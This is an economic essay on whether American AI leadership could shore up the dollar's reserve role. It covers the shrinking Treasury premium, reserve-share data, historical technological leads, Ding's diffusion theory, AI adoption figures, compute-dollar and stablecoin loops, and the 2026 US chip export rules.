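In earlier panics of this size, such as 2008 and March 2020, investors rushed into dollars. A chart in NBER's *What Drives Fluctuations in Exchange Rates?* shows that in late 2008 the premium on one-year Treasuries over other rich countries' bonds jumped from below half a percentage point to between 1.5 and 2 points at its peaks. In April 2025 the same premium, measured against euro assets, fell on the day of the tariff announcement. Between 1 and 21 April the dollar lost 6.5% against the euro, and the gap between ten-year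 American and German government bond yields widened by 48 basis points.

The dollar would normally rise when American bond yields rise relative to German ones. If American bonds pay 0.48 percentage points more each year than before, compared with German ones, an investor who holds them for ten years earns about 4.8% extra. That should attract money into dollars until the dollar has risen by about 4.8%. Instead it fell by 6.5%, leaving it about 11.3 points below the level that the change in yields would imply. When a country's currency falls while its borrowing costs rise, it is usually because investors want a higher return for holding any of its assets. This happens often in emerging markets but rarely in the United States.

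The benchmark assumes that investors did not change their expectations of the dollar's value in the distant future. Jiang and colleagues think they did, because the announcement made investors doubt that the dollar would keep its reserve role. The direct effect of tariffs should have been to strengthen the dollar, as a 15% tariff on both sides does in the model. But even a complete loss of the reserve role lowers the dollar by only 8.8% in the main version, and nobody thinks the United States lost all of it in three weeks, so something else must have contributed to the dollar's fall.

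Robin Brooks, an economist at Brookings, attributed the dollar's fall to weaker expectations of American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Brooks Says Dollar’s 2025 Drop Reflected Growth Fears, Not Reserve Shift* (2026). Growth fears explain the dollar's fall better than the rise in bond yields, because investors who expect a slowdown normally buy government bonds, which pushes yields down. Tariffs also raise prices, so fear of inflation could have pushed yields up. Neither fear easily explains why the Treasury premium fell. The premium on repo, short-term dollar loans secured by government bonds, rose on the news. Some investors apparently still wanted safe dollars but preferred not to hold them in Treasuries.

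The episode was less unusual when compared with earlier decades. According to Phenomenal World, the dollar and Treasuries became an automatic refuge only in the late 1990s. In the spring of 1987, the dollar fell below 150 yen, the United States imposed tariffs on Japanese electronics, and Japanese investors sold so many American bonds that the market slumped for six weeks. The dollar kept its role for decades afterwards.

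### An erosion that began in 2023

The better evidence for a lasting change comes from the years before the tariffs. The one-year Treasury premium over euro assets had turned negative by the summer of 2024, before Trump's election. For ten-year bonds, Jiang and colleagues compare Treasuries with corporate bonds insured against default. On this measure, the Treasury premium fell from about 90 basis points in 2023 to about 20 by the end of 2025, while the matching premium on repo stayed near 90.

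Foreigners' holdings changed similarly. Their share of American public debt shrank, but their share of safe private dollar debt stayed between 10% and 15%. Foreign savers have become warier of the US government than of American banks and companies.

One explanation is that the Treasury has issued too many bonds. In the model, if safe public debt grows from 94% to 155% of GDP, roughly where budget forecasts put it in 2036, the premium on it falls from 2% to 1.18%. The government then pays 0.82 percentage points more in interest, nearly as much as it would if all foreign demand disappeared, even though foreigners want dollars as much as before. The United States can therefore lose most of its cheap borrowing while the dollar remains the reserve currency.

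Extra supply explains only part of the decline. On its own, it would leave foreigners with about 36% of the larger public debt, but they now hold about 30%. To match the data more closely, Jiang and colleagues also have to cut foreigners' preference for safe dollar assets by three-quarters and assume that they favour private dollar debt over public. The yearly gain then drops to about 0.4% of GDP. They stress that they cannot tell from the model or the data whether American deficits are the main cause.

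The $33 trillion estimate uses 2016 holdings and the average premium for 1988–2017, so it values the privilege as it was before this erosion. Some of that wealth has probably gone already. Krishnamurthy told Stanford GSB (2026) that losing reserve status "is not like a bank run", because it does not happen overnight.

### Has the dollar held?

According to IMF figures, the dollar's share of central banks' reserves has declined slowly since 2015, and it fell much more before 1991. The older figures come from Wolf Street's *Status of US Dollar as Global Reserve Currency* (2025), except the 2015 figure, which comes from Miao.

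| Date | Dollar share of currency reserves | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 85% | American inflation was about to surge |
| 1991 | 46% | The low point after that inflation |
| 2015 | 66% | A recent peak |
| End of 2024 | 57.8% | The last figure before Trump's second term |
| June 2025 | 56.3% | The dollar had just fallen sharply |
| December 2025 | 56.4% | Almost no change in six months |
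| March 2026 | 57.2% | War had begun between the United States and Iran |
| June 2026 | 56.7% | The euro's share rose |

Small changes in these shares can mislead because exchange rates also affect them. Suppose a central bank holds $60 billion in dollars and euros worth $40 billion. If the euro rises by 10%, the euros are worth $44 billion and the dollar's share drops from 60% to 57.7%, though the bank has sold nothing. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, corrected the IMF's data for this effect. Exchange rates explained 92% of the drop in the dollar's share in the second quarter of 2025. That leaves a real shift of about a tenth of a percentage point, so central banks hardly sold any dollars in the months after the tariff shock.

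Brookings' *Is the US dollar’s reserve currency status eroding?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with data up to early 2026. The dollar had fallen about 10% since the start of Trump's second term, but reserve managers had kept holding it, probably because they lacked a good alternative. Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month* found a slight rise in the dollar's share of reserves at the start of 2026.

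The latest figures are less favorable for the United States. In the second quarter of 2026 the dollar's share of reserves fell by half a point (EconoTimes, *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold*, 2026), and the euro's rose to 20.6%, its highest since 2014 (ПРАЙМ, *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%*, 2026). Bank of America thinks the published shares understate the shift. It estimates that reserve managers moved almost a percentage point of their assets from dollars to euros in those three months (NEWSru.co.il, *Bank of America*, 2026). On total reserves of $13.2 trillion, that would be around $130 billion.

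The IMF's shares also leave out gold. Central banks own roughly 36,000 tonnes of it, which would be worth about $4.6 trillion at $4,000 an ounce. If gold counted as a reserve currency at that price, the dollar's share would be about 42%. Most of the change in recent years came from the rising gold price rather than from purchases. But in a 2026 survey by the World Gold Council, 74% of central banks expected the dollar's share of reserves to be lower in five years. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026) reports another survey, in which only 5% of reserve managers planned to add dollars, while 16% planned to add euros and 32% gold.

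Central banks' next decisions about their reserves may depend on American trade policy. Goldberg and Hannaoui, economists at the New York Fed and Carnegie Mellon University, found that recent changes in countries' preference for dollar reserves mostly followed changes in their trade with the United States and in the dollar share of their debt. Countries diversified more when they had reserves to spare. Tariffs that lead a country to trade elsewhere could therefore reduce its need for dollars, even if its central bank has no political dispute with the United States.

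Brad Setser and Alex Etra make the strongest case that the dollar has kept its position, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026). They argue that the IMF's figures cover the wrong institutions. Official reserves have barely grown in ten years, while state banks and public pension funds have bought large amounts of foreign assets. China's banks report $3.3 trillion of foreign assets, almost as much as its central bank holds. About 70% of the state commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55% of China's official reserves in 2019, the latest year disclosed. Japan's main public pension fund has increased its foreign portfolio from about $400 billion in 2014 to about $1 trillion. American statistics also miss some central banks' Treasuries, because they count the bonds China has moved to European custodians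 as private holdings.

Setser and Etra argue persuasively that governments still use the dollar widely, but their evidence does little to show how cheaply the United States can borrow. Pension funds hold many American shares, which have been attractive recently in large part because of AI companies, and expect them to earn more than bonds. A Chinese state bank that lends dollars to a foreign government at 7% keeps the dollar in use but does not lend to Washington at a reduced rate. The premium on Treasuries can therefore keep shrinking while the world holds as many dollars as before.

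## Earlier technological leads: British industry, the atomic monopoly and Japanese electronics

The dollar's advantages have been shrinking since 2023, and a commanding lead in AI might restore them. Earlier technological leads give some idea of how likely that is. Britain led the world in industry for about a century, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and Japan led in memory chips for a little over a decade. Only Britain's lead coincided with a change in the dominant country, and the leading currency changed too early for industry to have been the main cause.

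### Britain's industrial century

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, counting handicrafts as well as factory goods:

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

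Britain's share of total world output was much lower, around 9% in 1870, because farming still made up most of the world economy.

London had replaced Amsterdam as the leading financial centre by about 1815, when Britain made less than a tenth of the world's manufactures. Britain's clearer advantage at that time was in public finance. Between 1688 and 1815 its military spending rose fifteenfold in real terms while its economy tripled, and no rival state could tax and borrow on that scale. Industrial growth helped by enlarging the tax base, but most of that growth came after 1815.

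Sterling reached its widest use long after Britain began to industrialise. According to Miao, London became the world's financial centre by the middle of the nineteenth century, and the major economies had joined a gold standard centred on sterling by around 1880. By then, water-powered cotton mills were about a century old, and Britain's share of manufacturing was about to fall.

Other countries caught up even though Britain tried to keep its technology at home. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill, left for America anyway and rebuilt its machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory.

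The American economy outgrew the British one in the early 1870s, and by 1900 the United States was also the largest manufacturer. The dollar did not overtake sterling until some time between the First World War and 1929, so the currency lagged output by about half a century. Part of the delay came from American law. Until 1913, national banks could not open branches abroad or guarantee the bills that financed trade, and the country had no central bank to support a market in such bills. This fits Miao's view that economic power does not automatically become monetary power. If that is right, China could pass the United States in both AI and output and still wait decades for the yuan to replace the dollar.

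### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The atomic bomb gave the United States a much more one-sided lead. No other country had one until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first.

American officials hoped that the bomb would make Moscow more accommodating. Secretary of State James Byrnes shared that hope when he met other foreign ministers in London in September 1945, but he came home without an agreement. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.

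Iran is the best candidate for a diplomatic success of the American atomic monopoly. Soviet troops left the country in May 1946 under American pressure. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

The results were poor partly because the arsenal was tiny. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. All were stored as parts, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or leave the Soviet army unable to advance into western Europe.

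Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again. During the Berlin crisis he refused to hand atomic weapons over to the armed forces, telling his advisers that they were not ordinary military weapons because they killed women and children. Others wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, but no American government adopted the idea.

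In 1957 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard academic, argued that threats to use strategic nuclear weapons carried too high a risk of Armageddon to be credible. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers this the central problem that nuclear arms posed for the United States. The problem was worse once both sides had the bomb, but a milder version existed during the American monopoly because the Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by occupying much of Europe.

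Espionage shortened the American lead in atomic weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that this saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It still had to find uranium and build reactors itself, but it had good physicists and would probably have had a bomb by the early 1950s without Fuchs. American intelligence expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts who had not yet learned of it still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

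The atomic monopoly let the United States shrink its army while promising to defend western Europe, though nobody can show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked. The monopoly contributed little to the dollar's role. The Bretton Woods conference ended a year before the first atomic test, and the United States dominated the conference because it held most of the world's monetary gold and had the strongest economy. Unlike the atomic bomb, which was useful mainly as a threat, AI is a product that the leading country can sell every day.

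### Japan in the 1980s

In the early 1980s Japanese firms such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba overtook American ones in DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. A few years later they made about three-quarters of the world's supply. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985, and in 1986 Japan passed the United States in total semiconductor sales. Japanese firms also dominated consumer electronics.

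Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. In the interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recalled to Schneider that Kissinger had predicted Japan would eventually turn its economic strength into military power. In one poll from the late 1980s, more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat.

Japan's lead in chips lasted only until the 1990s. South Korea's Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and American firms regained first place in semiconductors as a whole soon afterwards, helped by Intel's processors. Japanese share and land prices had collapsed by then. The yen never made up more than about a tenth of the world's foreign exchange reserves.

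In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the international relations scholar David Kang argues that Japan never had much chance of matching the American economy because its population was too small. He also blames a complacent political culture. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3% a year, it would have reached about $11 trillion by 2019, at 2010 prices, instead of $6.2 trillion. Kang puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, but it was closer to half, so Japan needed about twice the American income per head to match the American economy, not three times.

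Ding replies that Japan did come close, since in the early 1990s its GDP reached 71% of the American level and its GDP per head about 85%. These two figures must use different prices, because with half as many people and 85% of American income per head, Japan's economy would have been a little over 40% as large. The 71% reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was unusually expensive.

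China's position also depends on whether GDP is measured at market exchange rates or adjusted for prices. Ding puts China's GDP at around 65% of America's and concludes that it has further to go than Japan had. But after adjusting for China's lower prices, its economy passed the American one in 2014, according to Miao, and it is now about 30% larger. Ding prefers to measure power by combining GDP with GDP per head. Multiplying the two at adjusted prices gives China about 40% of the American level today, slightly above Japan's peak of about 35%. At market exchange rates China scores only 10%, well short of Japan's peak.

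### Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding thinks the Americans who feared Japan were watching the wrong industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner on the usual view, that a great power becomes the hegemon "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Leading sectors are new, fast-growing industries such as cotton in the 1780s or memory chips in the 1980s. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies matter more. These keep improving, have uses in most industries and work best alongside other inventions. In his view, the country that spreads such a technology across its whole economy gains the most, wherever it was invented.

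Electricity shows why this takes so long. Early factories ran all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts, so the layout of the building depended on the engine. Large gains came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the work. These gains also required power stations, new buildings and many engineers who could adapt electricity to particular trades. Ding says such technologies have often taken four or five decades to have their full effect.

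In his account, Britain pulled ahead in the first industrial revolution because iron machinery spread gradually through many trades, although the cotton industry drew more attention. James Watt's steam engine mattered less than the large number of mechanics who could install and repair machines. Many of them learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.

Between 1870 and 1914, Germany had the best chemists and the most advanced chemical industry. The United States overtook Britain in productivity by using machine tools and interchangeable parts to make products such as sewing machines and bicycles. Its land-grant universities, founded with gifts of federal land, taught practical mechanical engineering all over the country.

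Japan's productivity reached about 90% of the American level before it stalled in the 1990s. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall, but he emphasises that Japanese companies were slower to adopt computers, especially in services. Japan concentrated its software training in a few elite centres, while American universities set up computer science departments more freely and the United States also attracted many foreign engineers.

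The Soviet case also supports his argument. The Soviet Union had more science PhDs than the United States and spent heavily on research, but the CIA observed in a 1969 report that new techniques spread poorly through its planned economy. A government can copy a bomb with one concentrated project, but computerising an economy requires thousands of managers to change how they work, and stolen blueprints help little with that.

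Ding measures a country's AI skills by counting the universities with at least one researcher who has published at one of the three top AI conferences. When he spoke to Schneider in 2023, about 400 American universities and about 100 Chinese ones met this standard. He set the bar low because he wants to know how many places can train ordinary AI engineers. He also sorted international rankings of science and technology into measures of innovation and of diffusion, such as the use of cloud computing. China ranked about 30 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. Ding concluded that the United States was better placed to benefit from AI.

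The count of universities is a crude measure because it ignores how many students each one trains and what engineers learn at work. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding's theory does not specify in advance which kinds of training work, so he risks judging them by the outcome. Ding replies that the institutions have changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees but still serve the same function. The book's test of the link between software training and computer use across many countries strengthens the theory, but the claim about great powers rests on only a few cases.

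Drezner doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology early enough for the theory to be useful. Ding points to research that identifies them by counting how many different fields of patents use a technology's vocabulary. This objection matters much less for AI, which already has uses in nearly every industry. Drezner also objects that the theory ignores politics. Ding admits that the politics needs more study, and suggests that governments may neglect diffusion because its benefits are spread thinly, while the firms in a favoured industry lobby for support.

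### Would AGI supply the missing skills?

In Ding's theory, a technology spreads slowly largely because too few people know how to apply it. AGI might be able to do that work itself. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes this case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI will be able to do whatever lets skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. Patel adds that an AGI could read a company's files in minutes and pass on what it learned to its copies. An employer who had tested one copy would also know what the next one could do, which isn't true of job applicants.

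Patel thinks companies were not using AI more widely in late 2025 because the models could not yet learn on the job as people do, so he calls slow diffusion an excuse. He expected models to take another five to ten years to learn this way as well as humans. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Engineers could train a model to do this, but it would not be worth building a new training process for every small task in every laboratory.

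The comparison with immigrants has limits. Most immigrants take existing jobs in firms that already know how to use them, and even so a foreign doctor may wait years for a licence. The large gains from electricity came from reorganising factories. An AGI could design a better factory in an afternoon, but the owner would still have to pay for it, get permits and decide when to scrap the old machines. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes the related point that people use electrical appliances rather than electricity itself, so somebody had to invent the appliances first. AGI could speed up that kind of invention more easily than it could speed up the construction of factories.

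AGI would probably shorten the delay a lot for computer work, but much less for work that needs new equipment or a regulator's approval. Ding told Schneider that his own estimate of several decades might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world".

If AGI ends the shortage of skills, it also removes Ding's main reason for expecting the United States to do well. Having 400 universities that can train AI engineers would matter less if any company could rent a model with expert skills. A country's success would then depend more on its access to the best models, the compute to run them, and how willing its firms and government were to reorganise.

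### Who is adopting AI faster?

The United States leads in AI models but not in their use. In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI, ranking the country 21st in the world, up from 24th, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%. By the second quarter, the American share was 33.0%, still 21st, and the world average was 18.8%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* found that countries that had invested early in digital infrastructure and AI skills were ahead. This finding supports Ding's emphasis on skills, but not his prediction that the United States would lead in diffusion.

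China lags on this measure too, according to IP CloseUp's *Surprise Stats* (2026). Microsoft bases its estimates on adjusted data from its own products, so the estimates are probably less reliable for China, where people mostly use domestic AI services.

Surveys of Chinese companies and professionals give a very different impression. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports several of them in *China Focus* (2026). For American companies, *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites payment records from Ramp, a firm that handles corporate spending.

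| Group | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age Americans, second quarter of 2026 | At least 90 minutes of AI use a month | 33.0% |
| American businesses in Ramp's data, September 2026 | Any payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Chinese companies in a KPMG survey, third quarter of 2026 | AI agents in the IT department | 81% |
| Companies worldwide in the same survey | AI agents in the IT department | 69% |
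| Chinese professionals in a survey by the recruitment site Zhaopin and several universities, November 2026 | AI use at least once a week | 97.5% |

Only the two KPMG figures are directly comparable. They put Chinese firms ahead of the world average, but not necessarily ahead of American firms. People who answer a recruitment site's survey are much more likely than the average Chinese worker to work at a computer. Benaich also stresses that a company that pays for AI may get little benefit from it.

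The rate of change is more informative. In 2018, fewer than 3% of American companies told the US Census Bureau that they had tried machine learning. The rise to 55.9% among Ramp's customers exaggerates the growth, because they are not a cross-section of American business. Even so, AI seems to be spreading much faster than electricity did. In China, the share of professionals who used AI every day rose by 16 percentage points in a year, to 47.8%. Another survey there found that 13.4% of companies had added AI "digital employees" to their official headcount, an early sign of the kind of diffusion Patel expects.

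American and Chinese AI developers also specialize in different kinds of work. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reproduces an August 2026 RAND report that compares them. Only about a fifth of the companies in each country build general-purpose models. The American companies concentrate more on software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, and the Chinese ones on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. RAND counted developers, not the factories or hospitals that use their products, so its data do not show which country gets more out of AI. But if AGI made office work cheap everywhere, more of the remaining advantage would come from machines that can do physical work, and China has an unusually large number of companies trying to build them.

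## Chips and computing sold in dollars

A country that leads in AI can sell it abroad, and the currency it sells in may matter. After 1973, countries that imported oil needed dollars to pay for it, and the exporters lent many of those dollars back to the United States. Several writers now expect chips and computing to support the dollar in the same way. They are right that much of the money ends up in American companies, but so far very little of it has lowered the US government's borrowing costs. Control over who can buy the chips gives the US government more direct power.

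### From oil to computing

When the price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours earned more dollars than they could spend. *Forget petrodollars, 'chip-dollars' show U.S. power now flows from tech dominance* (Ma, 2026) traces the petrodollar to a 1974 deal in which Saudi Arabia agreed to price its oil in dollars and invest its surplus in American assets, especially Treasury bonds, in return for American military protection of the region.

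Fu and Huang describe a similar loop for AI in a Project Syndicate essay (2026). Data centres turn electricity into computing power, which companies rent. Once a firm has rebuilt its work around AI, the rent becomes a regular expense, like fuel. If American-linked companies supply most of the computing and charge in dollars, firms everywhere will need a steady supply of dollars.

The second half of the loop is payments, because an AI agent that reorders stock or books a lorry needs to pay without waiting for a person. Fu and Huang expect agents to use stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. Issuers back that promise with safe assets, including large amounts of Treasury bills, the US government's short-term debt. More automated payments would mean more lending to the US government. Nobody in Washington seems to be directing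 this, since each company has its own commercial reasons for taking part.

Agarwala's *The Monetary Order of the AI Age* (2026) calls the loop the "compute-dollar" and considers it harder to escape than the petrodollar. Two governments could agree to trade oil in another currency, but the paper argues that the dollar is built into cloud billing and online marketplaces for AI. This overstates the difficulty, because the large American cloud companies already bill many customers in euros, yen and other currencies, and changing the currency on an invoice is much easier than finding another supplier.

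### One data centre's dollars

Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi builds a data centre for $10 billion and spends half of that on chips. The $10 billion is invented, but the chips' share is close to Deutsche Bank's estimate of more than 50%.

1. The company gets an American export licence, which the United Arab Emirates needs for advanced chips.
2. It pays $5 billion to Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The money moves between two bank accounts in New York.
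3. Nvidia keeps $3.5 billion for its staff, taxes, research and shareholders. It pays $1.5 billion to suppliers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips, and SK Hynix in South Korea, which makes the memory.
4. The suppliers exchange some of their dollars for local money to pay wages. They and their shareholders save the rest, and a Korean household may put its part into American shares.
5. The data centre opens and rents computing to an Indian bank, which pays in dollars.

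Most of the $5 billion now belongs to Americans or has gone into American shares, and little of it has reached the Treasury. The money was already in the dollar system, because Abu Dhabi earned it by selling oil. If Abu Dhabi hadn't spent it on the Nvidia order, it might have lent it to the US government by buying Treasury bonds.

### Two different loops

Mallika Sachdeva, a currency strategist at Deutsche Bank, writes of a "chip-dollar". According to her figures, which Ma reports, world trade in chips has exceeded trade in oil and gas for the first time. Asia outside China earns as large a surplus from chips as the Gulf does from petroleum, but American firms still collect 70% of the industry's profits. Foreigners now buy more than twice as much in American shares as in Treasuries, and South Korean households have 90% of their equity exposure in the United States, presumably not counting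 Korean shares.

Sachdeva's account partly answers the objection that most chip exporters are Asian. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia were foreign too, and the petrodollar worked because they earned dollars and had to save them somewhere.

But her mechanism runs in the opposite direction to Fu and Huang's. In their loop, the rest of the world pays American companies for computing, which reduces the American trade deficit and leaves foreigners with fewer dollars to save. In hers, American companies buy chips from Asia, which increases the deficit, and Asian savers send the dollars back to the United States. Both loops generate payments in dollars, but only hers brings in much foreign saving.

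That saving goes mainly into shares, whose buyers don't give up interest for safety, so the United States earns no seigniorage from it. Shares are also a poor refuge. Sachdeva notes that American shares are three times as volatile as Treasuries, and technology shares up to ten times. She also warns that Asian savings finance the same American companies that buy Asian chips. If those companies cut their spending, Asia would earn fewer dollars just as its American shares lost value.

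Invoicing in dollars is, by itself, worth little to the United States. Suppose foreigners spend $500 billion a year on American computing and keep enough in dollar accounts to cover two months of bills. That adds about $83 billion to their dollar balances. Even at the high estimate of a 2% interest gap, the United States gains $1.7 billion a year, compared with $317 billion from the dollar's entire international role.

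Stablecoins are the only direct link to government debt. Their total value rose from $205 billion in January 2025 to over $317 billion by early 2026, and about 97% of them are tied to the dollar, as Agarwala reports. Tether, the largest issuer, held $141 billion of Treasuries by late 2025, more than South Korea did. The Bank for International Settlements found that a $3.5 billion inflow into stablecoins can lower the yield on three-month Treasury bills by 2.5–3.5 basis points within ten days.

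These amounts are still small for the Treasury. If stablecoins were backed entirely by Treasuries, their issuers would own about 1% of a $30 trillion debt. Tether pays its customers no interest, so it keeps the interest it receives from the Treasury. At 4%, $5.6 billion a year of the hegemon tax goes to a private company.

AI has had little to do with the growth of stablecoins. Most of Agarwala's examples are of people in countries such as Argentina, Turkey and Nigeria who want a steadier currency than their own. The best evidence of machines paying each other comes from x402, a system that the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It had handled 75 million transactions by that December, which would total $7.5 million if they averaged ten cents each.

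### Was oil ever the reason?

The economist Matías Vernengo rejects the premise of the comparison. In *The Dollar’s Power Never Came From Oil* (Jacobin, 2026), he argues that monetary hegemony rests on a structure of fiscal, financial, productive and military power that takes a very long time to build. In his view, it does not depend mainly on which commodities countries trade, and technological superiority is a secondary factor.

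The dates support Vernengo. The dollar was already the main reserve currency, and the main currency for oil, before the Saudi deal. Khanna (2026), in *From petrodollar to AI dollar*, puts the petrodollar's heyday between the 1970s and the early 2010s. Yet within that period, from 1977 to 1991, the dollar lost almost half its share of reserves. Pricing oil in dollars may have limited the fall, but it could not make up for a loss of confidence in the issuer.

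Khanna thinks AI could create new demand for dollars without becoming a true successor to the petrodollar. That seems about right. If companies rent most of their AI from American suppliers, they'll have one more reason to use a currency they already use, but the US government will still have to convince lenders its bonds are safe.

### Who has the computing?

The compute-dollar also depends on the United States keeping most of the supply. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify was in the United States and 15% in China. Their list covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reasons not to disclose what they own. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, though the American lead is probably real.

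A country can also host AI chips that it does not control. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose to measure a country's independence by the share of its computing that comes from sovereign sources, and by a similar share for advanced models. If American cloud companies own 80 of every 100 AI chips that a country uses, its sovereign share of computing is at most 20%, even if all the chips are on its own soil. They compare this arrangement to an air force that flies from another country's aircraft carriers.

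Countries can avoid some payments to American companies by using Chinese AI models. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A Brazilian company that runs one pays nothing to an American AI developer, though the model is some months behind the best. The company still needs chips and will probably buy them from Nvidia.

A complete exit would also need Chinese chips. Tao and Chi (2026) quote the industry analyst Xiang Ligang in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the state-owned Global Times. Xiang concedes that training the largest models still takes advanced hardware, but he says that many tasks in everyday use "don't need high-end chips at all". In June, Huawei and a branch of China Mobile tested Huawei's chips on a live telephone network. This single trial by two Chinese companies doesn't show that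 foreign customers would choose the same hardware.

### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, and three months later it reversed the decision (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 the administration agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case.

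By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to buyers with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two companies had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of such chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, although it still had approval.

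Chinese companies could also rent computing from data centres abroad, but a new rule closed most of that route on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters in any country to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

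Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that work as one system count together, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also applies to American chips that a foreign company has built into its own servers.

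Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, whoever the final customer is, because American officials think the chips might leak to China from there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company must apply for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor nearby can buy without one. The exemption should increase the American share of the region's computing. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls, a threat that resembles secondary sanctions on foreign banks.

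The Treasury, which also manages financial sanctions, helped write this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury's involvement may reflect a quarrel between departments more than a grand strategy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China.

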